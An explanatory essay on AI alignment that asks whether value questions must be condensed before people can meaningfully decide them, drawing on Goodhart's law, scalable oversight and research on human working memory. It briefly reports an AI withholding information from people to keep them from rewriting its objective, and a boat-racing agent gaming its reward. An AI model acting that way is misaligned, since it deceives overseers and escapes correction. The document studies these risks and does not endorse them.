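# Whether value questions must be reduced to human scale before people can decide them

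## Background: letting people settle value questions as they arise

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on what people value. Designers usually start by giving a system an objective, such as a score to maximise or a list of rules. Every objective leaves cases out, and many of those cases depend on value questions, which are questions about what is better, fairer or worth pursuing that the facts alone do not settle. One response is deferral, in which the system asks people about value questions its designers did not foresee and acts on their answers. Deferral spares designers from having to settle ethics in advance, and it keeps authority with people. It also assumes that the people asked can understand the question well enough for their answer to express what they care about.

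### Goodhart's law

The case for deferral begins with the problems that arise when designers fix an objective and let a system pursue it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI developers cannot easily avoid using measures as targets. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that people have to check an answer carefully to tell whether it is helpful or accurate, so developers train a second model to predict people's preferences and use its predictions as a stand-in that takes less human effort.

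*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a simple failure of this kind. OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

Simple statistics help explain the law. Suppose a developer cares about a goal G but selects the options that score highest on a measure M. An option can score highly because it is good or because the measure errs in its favour. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of strong selection depends on how often very large errors occur relative to very large true values. As these errors become more frequent, the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, and further optimisation gains nothing. If they are more frequent still, the correlation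 turns negative. The expected value of G among options that score at least q, written E[G | M ≥ q], then falls as q rises, so harder optimisation does harm.

In the boat race, anyone watching the screen could see the failure. The designers knew what winning a race meant and could change the reward. When nobody can fully say what the true aim is, people have no complete standard to check the measure against.

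People's values may not be fixed. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, an essay, cites a 1950 survey of Americans. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be allowed to report freely from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be allowed to report freely from the Soviet Union. When interviewers reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. The essay argues that most respondents cared about both press freedom and their country, and that the first question drew their attention to one of the two. On this view, it makes no sense to ask which answer was the real one, and people's positions on issues that have not yet come up are even less settled. This gives an optimising system another way to go wrong, since it could raise its score by changing the circumstances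 that people's answers depend on. *Goodhart*, an essay from a series on Goodhart's law, concludes that designers should stop looking for people's "True Values" and work out how a system could learn values without them.

### Leaving the objective open

Lawyers and economists have long faced a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance, and hardly anyone can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which does not cover a hurricane destroying the crop. The parties may fail to imagine a contingency or find it too costly to draft for. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, arguing that designers cannot list every case and that they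 lose something whenever they translate complex values into a reward.

Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps on purpose. If they expect to know more later, they can plan to renegotiate or let a court fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a natural parallel in AI, where a designer can put off decisions about the objective until more information comes in. They also warn that a system that predicts people will rewrite its objective may withhold the information they need to do so, in order to preserve the objective it already has.

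Assistance games formalize the idea of an open objective. A person and an AI assistant share one reward function, but the assistant is initially uncertain about it and has to learn it from what the person does and says. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. That method rewards single responses that people rate highly, so it discourages clarifying questions.

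An assistant that can ask questions still needs a rule for when to ask them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) considers both the user's effort in reading and answering a question and the loss from receiving the wrong action. In a made-up case, an assistant thinks it 70% likely that the user wants one action and 30% likely that the user wants another. The right action is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one is worth nothing, so acting on the best guess is worth 7 on average. A reliable answer would raise that to 10, so the assistant should ask if the user's effort would subtract less than 3.

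The calculation works because the user already has an intent and can report it. In that paper's experiments, a language model played the user, and the researchers gave it the intent. A person who meets a new value question may have nothing to report until they have thought it through, and that thinking is most of the effort.

Developers of current AI systems face a simpler version of the same choice. *Trustworthy agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how agents run into situations their plans did not cover. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. They can resolve some of these gaps by looking up information, but others are matters of preference or intent that only the user can settle. An agent that stops for all of those loses most of its usefulness.

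### What each form of asking hands over

Deferral is meaningful when the outcome depends on the person's values in the way those values call for. How meaningful it can be depends partly on the form of the question. For example, a hospital's AI scheduler might find that it can shorten the average wait for surgery by postponing a few rare and complicated operations. Whether shorter waits for many patients justify longer waits for a few is a value question, and the scheduler could put it to the staff in several ways.

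A system could show people two schedules and ask which is better. Much of chat model training relies on comparisons like this, which are quick and need no technical vocabulary. But people can only give a verdict. They cannot say that both schedules are bad, or that they preferred one for a reason that won't apply next month. When developers train a model to predict these verdicts, its predictions also stand in for the person's view of every pair they never saw.

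The scheduler could instead present one plan for approval, which gives the person a veto. This works well if the person understands the plan. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) call approval of AI-written work without comprehension meaningless. They propose that independent auditors make the responsible staff explain their work without AI help, and that development stop if the staff cannot. People also tire of approving things. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users of that coding agent tend to switch to automatic approval, although they also interrupt more often when something looks unusual. That may be a sensible way for them to use their attention, as long as the steps that raise value questions look unusual.

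Writing a principle gives people more say over content but less over individual cases. The hospital's staff might rule that no patient may wait more than twice the average time. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to generate feedback for training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes such principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment. Anthropic, for example, trains its models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long description of the values and behaviour it intends for them. But people write a principle, like any contract, before they see the cases it will apply to, so it can fail to cover some of them. The rule about waiting times does not cover a patient whose condition suddenly worsens.

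A menu of options shows the person how much of one valued thing each choice gives up for another. The scheduler might offer four schedules, each with its average wait, longest wait and number of postponed operations. The person makes the choice, but whoever draws up the menu has already decided which schedules and effects to show. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that human review can become a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. They would ask whether the person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest what the machine proposes. By that test, a menu can be better or worse than a single plan, depending on whether the person could have thought of a schedule that wasn't on it.

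### A proposal from administrative law

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes something close to the menu for use in government. The article is about U.S. expert agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which handle matters too technical for legislators and judges. Their expertise makes them effective but also makes their decisions hard for outsiders to follow. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during deliberations over a technical emissions case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts that cannot judge the substance of a decision check the procedure instead, and the procedure has itself become a burden. A recent revision of the national air standard for fine particles changed one number, but it took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble.

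Caputo would let AI do a good deal of the work in routine cases, such as claims for disability benefits, where officials match facts to fixed criteria. Decisions that trade emissions against economic disruption, or drug safety against patients' access to drugs, call for more restraint. Reasonable people disagree about these decisions even when the science is clear, and in Caputo's view no technical system can give them the democratic legitimacy they need. An AI system that claimed to resolve them would risk "values laundering", hiding a normative choice behind an appearance of neutrality. Caputo would instead have AI lay out the tradeoffs, identify who gains and loses under each policy, and present the choice in terms that democratic institutions can evaluate, leaving the decision to those institutions.

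This answers the question of who decides, but the AI system still chooses which tradeoffs to show and how to word them. Caputo accepts that designers must stop such framing from manipulating the people deliberating. Even honest framing has limits, because members of Congress divide their time among hundreds of policy areas and the exercise is meant to save them from reading the full record. Caputo sees a related risk in a tool that would help citizens comment on proposed rules, since it might force varied concerns into ready-made categories and miss nuance.

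### Oversight when people cannot follow the work

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2016 definition about using limited human oversight effectively in training, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the main methods. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling passes part of the judging to other trained models, in layers that ultimately depend on human judgment. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of reasoning. Some proposals also use factoring, splitting a question into smaller ones and combining the answers.

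The evidence for these methods is uneven. Scoring steps works best in mathematics and programming, where someone can often check each step, while the support for debate is still mostly theoretical. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes it as unclear whether such methods work on research tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company has used them in production. Value questions are even harder in one respect, because an overseer (the person whose judgments train or direct the system) can sometimes check a proof against a known result, but can check a ruling on who should wait longer for surgery only against people's own judgment.

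Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. *Atria Dawn* (2026) gives some idea of how this looks inside a project that made heavy use of AI agents to build a language model for research and engineering. It analyses 769 task records from 56 participants, together with the agents' logs. Among participants in execution roles, people made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and 85.5% of decisions about methods or parameters. Agents had proposed the option in 16.9% of the decisions about goals and 55.4% of those about methods.

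A second measure comes from the logs of 22 participants. For each day, the authors divided the number of actions a participant's agents had taken over the preceding seven days by the number of prompts the participant had written in that time. The median ratio rose from 11.0 to 28.5 between August 7 and September 4, 2026, and the differences between participants widened. People still made the decisions, and each decision now set off more agent actions, so the authors do not interpret the rise as growing autonomy. But each decision also rested on a longer chain of agent work than one person could inspect closely, and the authors fear that people may end up as reviewers who can only say "yes".

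The participants had not reached that point. Of the 627 main outputs whose fate could be established, 354 were substantively revised, usually by an agent acting on human feedback. The participants were also specialists making choices about their own project, many of them technical, so they were in an easier position than a legislator or hospital manager facing an unfamiliar tradeoff. The 93.4% figure shows who had the final say, but not how much of the matter they understood when they decided.

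People can hold only a little in mind at once, so must value questions be reduced to a few options and considerations before people can decide them? If so, which questions can be reduced this way so that the outcome still depends on what people value, and what should happen to the rest?

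## The argument that deferral requires compression

One argument for answering yes has six steps, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. Suppose an AI system develops a treatment that halves the speed of ageing while a person takes it. The system also draws up a release plan covering who gets the treatment first, who pays and how fast production grows. The supporting forecasts run to forty thousand pages on pensions, careers, inheritance, births and the gap between rich and poor countries. The plan raises value questions that the system's designers never considered, so the system submits the plan to a panel of twelve citizens.

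The panel has a week, which is too little time to read forty thousand pages, so the system writes a ten-page summary with three versions of the plan. In the first, the manufacturer sells the treatment to anyone who can pay. In the second, governments buy it and hand it out free by lottery. In the third, governments give it free to the oldest people first. The panellists read the summary, argue about it and choose a version. They have answered the question in the summary, but it is less clear that they have settled how to release the treatment.

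### The six steps

1. To defer a question to a person is to let that person's judgment settle it.
2. A person can judge only what they can represent to themselves.
3. A person can represent only a little at once, and some value questions are large.
4. So someone must reduce a large question before putting it to a person.
5. If the reduction changes which option the person's values would favour, the person's ruling answers a different question.
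6. So a system can meaningfully defer only those questions that survive reduction.

Representing a question has to mean more than repeating the summary's wording, since a panellist could do that without understanding what any of the plans would do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests a more demanding test, based on whether a decision-maker can reason about a decision, explain it, make predictions about it, challenge it and revise it. A panellist who represents the lottery plan in this sense could work out what happens to a winner who moves abroad, and could name a fact that would change their mind. The same paper mentions scope insensitivity, the failure of human judgment to scale with the size of very large harms. For example, a panellist can know that a plan leaves out a billion people and still react much as they would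 if it left out a million.

According to the paper, decision-makers far removed from a system may end up checking whether someone else understands it. If that counts as judging, a person could decide a question that only a trusted adviser can represent, and the argument's second step would need to be weakened.

Limited capacity also doesn't by itself show that reduction is needed, because the limit is on what people can hold in mind "at once". Someone who spends a year reading the forecasts with a notebook takes in far more than that. But their notes are a reduction, and so is whatever they remember of chapter one by the time they reach chapter thirty. Reduction still happens, but the person who will decide does it. The panellists have only a week, so they depend on a reduction that somebody else made.

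### Whether people are the standard of correctness

The first step gives a person's judgment the last word. One possible reason is that people cannot be wrong about their own values in the way they can be wrong about facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, come close to this view in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where they write that human preferences define a set of cases in which people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. They add that human values keep evolving and that AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

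Their experiments concern facts. People and an AI fact-checker judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers was accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people's majority verdicts were right 71.3% of the time and the AI's 60.5%. Passing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people could also see the evidence the AI had gathered. The researchers could measure accuracy because careful raters had already labelled every sentence as accurate or inaccurate. On value questions they have no such labels and rely instead on a definition, which no experiment could show to be wrong.

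Bridgers, Jain and colleagues had made the same claim in an earlier blog post, and a commenter objected that it was a convenient assumption that works on easy problems and fails on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, so a single answer does not directly reveal an underlying truth, and someone has to interpret it before acting on it. A panellist might vote for the lottery on Monday and say on Tuesday, in a general discussion of medical ethics, that chance should never decide who gets treated. The definition gives the system no way to determine which statement is accurate.

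The objection defeats the claim that whatever people answer is correct, but not the narrower claim that human values have to be values that people hold. If nobody would endorse a release plan even after careful thought in good conditions, the plan cannot be in line with human values. The narrower claim is enough to justify asking people, but it does not make an answer authoritative if they gave it after a week with ten pages of material. The conditions under which people answer therefore matter a great deal.

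Another defence of the first step rests on authority. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that even an AI that understood human values perfectly should not choose scientists' research questions, because such decisions draw their authority from human deliberation, however accurately an AI could predict the result. Similarly, a perfect forecast of an election would not put anyone in office. The paper concedes that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. It also sets conditions, including that people endorse what they adopt for reasons they can state and that they keep real authority to reject proposals. A bad summary undermines this defence too, because the panellists' reasons would then concern a different plan from the one the system carries out.

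Accuracy still affects whether a system will defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) formally models an AI that can wait for a person's decision or act without it. In this model, a rational AI always defers to a better-informed person and never to a less-informed one. The panel is much less informed than the system that wrote the forecasts. If designers want the system to wait for the panel's ruling, they need a reason other than the panel's knowledge of the facts.

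### Measuring what a summary loses

Compression is faithful when the person chooses from the summary what their values would favour on the full question, or something nearly as good. A formula makes this precise. Let v(a) be the value of option a by the person's own values, once everything in the full question counts. Let a_S be the option the person chooses after reading summary S. The loss from the summary is

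L(S) = max v(a) − v(a_S)

where the maximum covers every option in the full question, including those the summary leaves out. The loss is zero when the person picks the best option and positive otherwise.

Suppose that one panellist's values, applied to all forty thousand pages, would give the sale 30 points out of 100, the lottery 60 and the oldest-first plan 75. A fourth plan, missing from the summary, would get 80. It also starts with the oldest but goes more slowly in countries whose pension funds would otherwise run out. If the panellist chooses the oldest-first plan, the loss is 5 points.

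Now suppose the summary also omits the fact that people who stop taking the treatment age very fast for several years. Anyone who buys it and later loses their income would be in serious trouble. The panellist doesn't know this and chooses the sale because it reaches the most people soonest, and the loss is 50. The panellist would still choose the sale if the fourth plan were added to the menu, but adding the missing fact would cut the loss to 5.

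A small loss is not enough to make deferral meaningful. If the system could predict the panellist's values perfectly, it could replace the ten pages with one line recommending the fourth plan. A trusting panellist would lose nothing by accepting the recommendation, but the choice would have come from the system's prediction. One test is whether people with different values would reach different choices from the same summary, each suited to their own values. The one-line recommendation would lead all of them to the same plan. The list of tradeoffs that Caputo wants AI to prepare for democratic institutions does better, because a reader who cares most about speed and one who cares most about equal access can use it to reach different plans.

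The fact-checking experiments give some reason to worry about recommendations. When Jain and colleagues showed people the AI's reasoning together with its verdicts, people did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong than they would have unaided. Search results and quoted evidence, shown without a verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

### When nobody has a view of the full question

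The formula assumes that v exists. But no panellist has considered the full question, and perhaps none has a view of it that a summary could distort.

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews evidence for this possibility. He considers three views: people have values but may report them with bias, people know their values directly, or people construct their values when asked. He finds the research most compatible with the third. If he is right, the panellist may not have valued the oldest-first plan at 75 points until someone asked, and the number may depend on how that person asked.

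Much of the evidence comes from simple gambles. In one study, run on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. When people chose between the bets, they picked each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the second. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second one higher.

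Both bets fit on an index card, so the question was small enough for these people to represent in full, but they still gave no single answer to which bet they valued more. Economists tried hard to eliminate such reversals. They finally succeeded in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present when a panel rules once on a treatment for ageing.

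Researchers who survey the public about the value of wetlands or clean air face the same difficulty. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) argue that people do not hold such values in monetary form, and that the survey process creates the figure it is meant to measure. They want survey designers to see themselves as architects building a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists uncovering an existing one.

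One experiment they describe suggests that people don't construct their values entirely from the question. Researchers asked two groups how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple or fraction of a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. The groups gave almost the same multiples. For a death caused by alcohol, the averages were 0.91 and 0.89, so the implied dollar values differed by a factor of about a hundred. The dollar values therefore depended on the standard in the question. But across the 34 causes the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94, so people did have a stable view of which deaths were more serious.

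This fits the more moderate account in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, where Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they construct specific preferences from more basic values. A panellist may have no score for any of the release plans but still firmly believe that nobody should lose a treatment they depend on because they lost their job.

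Basic values of this kind provide a partial standard, which uses every scoring consistent with the values the panellist already holds instead of a single scoring v. If some other plan beats the chosen one on all of these scorings, the summary has misled the panellist, even though no single scoring is the true one. If the scorings differ on which plan is better, the formula gives no answer. The sale would probably fail this standard once the effects of stopping the treatment became known. The choice between the lottery and the oldest-first plan might remain open however much the panellist read.

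### Two tests that compare rulings

Two tests of a summary do not need a standard, because they compare rulings with each other rather than with a view of the full question.

In the first test, several authors independently and in good faith reduce the plan to ten pages, and similar panels each rule on one version. If the panels agree, the ruling probably does not depend on one author's selection or wording. The test extends what Slovic calls description invariance, the principle that a preference between options should not depend on their descriptions. It is stricter than that principle because honest summaries of forty thousand pages will differ in content as well as wording.

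Agreement between panels can mislead if the people who wrote their summaries share a blind spot. If the writers all work from the same AI forecasts, and the effects of stopping treatment appear only in an appendix, every summary may leave them out. Disagreement can also mislead, because two panels might split when their members differ or when two plans are so close that either choice would lose almost nothing. Organisers could estimate the effect of membership by giving the same summary to several panels and seeing how often they disagree. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence against the summaries.

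In the second test, the organisers add an item that the summary omitted and see whether the ruling changes. They cannot count on the panellists to supply missing items themselves because, as Gregory and colleagues put it, what is out of sight may be out of mind. If the panel abandons the sale after learning that people who stop the treatment age fast, then the omission of that fact determined the original ruling.

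A changed ruling does not always show that the omission was a mistake, because the panel may give a fact that arrives alone and late more weight than it would have had on page six of the original summary. The organisers can reduce this effect by giving a fresh panel a rewritten summary with the fact in its natural place. The number of possible additions is harder to deal with. A thousand omitted items form 499,500 pairs, and two items might change the ruling together when neither would alone. No one could test every combination, so someone has to guess which omissions matter, and supporters of the losing plans have a good motive to look for them.

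The second test seems more useful when the authors share sources, because one critic who has read the appendix can point out what every summary left out. But this works only if such a critic exists. When only the AI system can read the full record, the system also has to find the items that might overturn its own summary.

### How much loss to allow

The argument's conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version allows no loss, so L(S) must equal zero. By this standard, the system failed to defer meaningfully to the panellist who picked the oldest-first plan and lost 5 points. Most votes, jury verdicts and patients' decisions about surgery would also fail, because the people making them act on partial accounts. Since almost no human decision meets the standard, we can learn little about AI in particular from a system's failure to meet it. The standard also doesn't account for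 the alternatives to deferring, which are to act on a fixed objective or on the system's own guess about what people want. Either could lose much more than 5 points.

The weak version requires only that the loss stay within some tolerance. It is more plausible, but it leaves open who sets the tolerance. Whether 5 points are worth another month of the panel's time is itself a value question, though people can at least understand it.

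Keeping the loss within a tolerance is also hard, because the loss need not be proportional to the amount left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a related point in *Complexity of value* about specifying values for an AI. He imagines an exact definition of worthwhile happiness that takes up 1,000 bytes. An AI that received only 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example if the missing bytes were the ones requiring that someone be conscious to enjoy the happiness.

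Yudkowsky's example concerns an AI that must work without any further human advice. The panellists are in a better position because they bring their own values to the summary. A gap in the summary can hide a fact or an option from them, but it does not remove any of their values, and they can ask about what seems to be missing. Still, an author who keeps 95% of the material may keep less than 95% of the value. In the ageing case, leaving out one sentence from forty thousand pages made a 45-point difference.

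### Large questions and incompressible questions

The third step is that some value questions are large, but a large question is not necessarily one that can't be reduced without losing too much, which is the kind the conclusion concerns. A question is incompressible, for a given person and tolerance, if every human-scale summary of it loses more than the tolerance. One bad summary does not show that a question is incompressible, because a better author might have written a good one in the same ten pages.

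A recent result in mathematics shows that something can be very large without being incompressible. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It can be stated in one sentence: apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

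Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version also passed every check. So the first proof could be compressed, but compressing it into something a person can follow is taking longer. Rubinstein, a mathematician, is writing a guide in the style of classical number theory. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

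Mathematicians could accept the theorem without waiting for the guide. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives the reasons for trusting it. Experts had carefully vetted the statement, which was short enough for people to judge, two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof.

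The ageing panel cannot divide its work this way, because no such checker exists for values. Lean can check a proof because the rules for a valid step are fixed in advance. A program that certified a summary as faithful would need equally definite rules for how the panellists weigh an early death against a bankrupt pension fund. Anyone who could write those rules would already have specified the panel's values, which deferral was supposed to make unnecessary.

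Even in mathematics, a checker can certify only the statement someone gives it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and setting a, b and c to zero solves the equation. The post also examines 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. A reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily believe that a computer had confirmed that theorem. This is the error described in the fifth step, where a sound ruling answers a different question.

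Short statements can also leave out a great deal. According to Xena, one formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked them all. Similarly, "Free to the oldest first" depends on who counts as a resident, what happens to people without birth records and whether "free" includes the cost of travelling to a clinic.

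People's values may be incompressible even when a question can be compressed. Yudkowsky describes values as complex, meaning that the shortest program that specifies them would be long. He argues that there are far fewer short strings than long ones, so almost no 1,000-byte string has a description even ten bytes shorter, and it would be surprising if everything people care about followed from one simple principle. This is a reason to expect values to be complex, but it does not prove that they resemble a typical string. The argument also concerns exact specification, which the panel does not need. A summary can omit nearly all the detail in the forecasts and still be faithful, as long as it leads each panellist to the right plan.

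A simple outcome is more likely than the complexity of values might suggest. Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes an alien with all the values of a typical human and one much stronger wish, to fill the universe with matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. While the alien can't fulfill this wish, it behaves much like a person. But if a superintelligent AI acted on the alien's values, the resulting universe would be very simple, even though those values are at least as complex as any human's.

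Wei Dai thinks something similar might be true of people. Modest resources satisfy most human desires, so the few that keep growing could largely determine what people would do with a galaxy. The essay leaves open whether human values are like this.

One or two considerations might decide the panel's question however many others exist. Suppose that a panellist's considerations simply add up. Those in the summary favour the oldest-first plan over every rival by at least 30 points, and everything omitted could together shift any of these comparisons by at most 20. The panellist will then make the right choice from the summary, and the loss is zero. But someone must still examine the omitted material closely enough to establish the limit of 20.

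The calculation also fails if considerations multiply rather than add, and Wei Dai attaches the same caveat to the argument about outcomes. Extra years of life may be worth a great deal to someone free to use them and almost nothing to someone who isn't. If the treatment left people too tired to do anything they enjoyed, most of the reason for releasing it would be gone, and a summary that dropped the fatigue as a minor side effect would hide this.

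## What a person can hold in mind

One premise of the argument is that a person can represent only a little at once. Psychologists have long measured limits of this kind. People can briefly store only a few items, and they can relate only a few things to each other in a single judgment. The panellists can write down what they might forget, so a storage limit alone would not show that they need a summary. A limit on how much they can weigh together would be harder to get around.

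### From seven items to four

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and repeated it back. They recalled about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), about seven decimal digits or about five one-syllable words. A word drawn from a thousand possibilities carries about three times as much information as a decimal digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, someone who could recall seven digits would recall only two or three words. Miller concluded that short-term memory holds a roughly fixed number of units, or chunks, however much each one contains. But Miller suspected that the number seven was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" with no deeper meaning.

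Some of the other experiments come closer to judging an option with several features. When only the pitch of a tone varied, listeners could reliably tell about six tones apart. When six features varied, including loudness and duration, they could tell about 150 tones apart but judged each feature less accurately, distinguishing only two or three levels of each on average. A panellist who attends to ten features of a plan may also get only a rough impression of each, though identifying tones is very different from choosing a policy.

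Later researchers arrived at a lower number. People in memory tests often group items or rehearse them silently, which makes their capacity look larger than it is. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) gathered experiments that prevent this, for example by making people repeat a word while the items appear, and found an average limit of about four chunks. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with anything else in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people, but only four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. A later article, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

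Cowan lists seven views that oppose a single limit, including that short-term memories fade with time rather than run out of room, and that people have separate limits for different kinds of material. The figure of four also applies only to storage. Cowan leaves out tasks in which people must also keep intermediate results in mind, because those results take up some of the same room. In one such task, people compare each item in a series with the item a fixed number of places earlier, which is hard even when the gap is only three. Weighing release plans produces intermediate results too, so four may be too high an estimate for the panel.

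### How many variables people can relate

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, distinguish storing information from using it to constrain a decision. Someone can remember a telephone number without relating its digits to each other, but choosing between plans means relating their features. The researchers measure a relation's complexity by the number of things it connects. In *Relational knowledge* (2010), they give the example of "larger than", which connects two things, while an ordering of three people by height connects three. They put the human limit at one relation among four things at a time.

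Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed bar charts of invented data on everyday topics to 30 academic staff and graduate students who had experience reading this kind of data. The participants chose the wording that correctly described each chart. For example, a chart might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference between flavours depends on a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing.

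The researchers wanted to separate the number of variables from the amount of material. Each variable had two values, so a four-way interaction took 16 bars to show. They compared it with a pair of three-way interactions, which also took 16 bars and had about the same amount of text. In the four-way problem, participants had to relate more of the material at once.

Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence fell too, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

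This was a small experiment with one type of puzzle. Every problem had a correct answer, and none involved anyone's values. It is still the most relevant of these results because the participants were already skilled at the task and could see all the data in the charts. They failed at relating the variables, and a better memory would not have fixed that.

The distinction matters for tradeoffs because some can be worked through one consideration at a time. Suppose a plan has n features, each present or absent. If the features contribute independently, its value is

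v = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

where w₀ is a starting value, xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not, and wᵢ is what that feature is worth. A panellist can consider each feature in turn and keep a running total, so ten features require only 11 numbers. But if the worth of each feature can depend on all the others, the panellist may need a separate value for every combination, and ten features have 1,024 of them.

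The decision about who gets the ageing treatment first could easily involve interacting variables. Giving it to the oldest first has a larger advantage over a lottery if production grows slowly, because many old people would otherwise die waiting. Slow production matters less if the treatment does little for people over eighty, and that weak effect matters less in a country where few people reach eighty. A panellist who considers all this must relate four variables: the plan, the speed of production, the effect on people over eighty and the age of the population. The panellist's view of how strong a claim old people have compared with young people could be a fifth.

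Halford told the University of Queensland (1998) that people often recognise overload only after the event. In the later University of Queensland account, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and so make the wrong decision. The danger is greatest under time pressure or in unusual combinations of circumstances, and the panel faces both. A chemical plant operator may learn of a mistake when an alarm sounds, but a panel that overlooked an interaction between two considerations might never learn that its ruling went against its own values.

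### Whether people grasp size

A single consideration can be hard to weigh if it involves a large number. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta about birds that die in ponds of waste oil. They described a rule requiring owners to cover the ponds with wire nets, and asked respondents the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices, to save the birds. Each person saw one of three versions of the survey, in which the nets would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

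| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

Most of the statistical tests showed no significant difference between the groups. The researchers noted that samples at least twice as large might have made the differences significant, but the effect would still have been small, since a hundred times as many birds raised the mean payment by only 10%.

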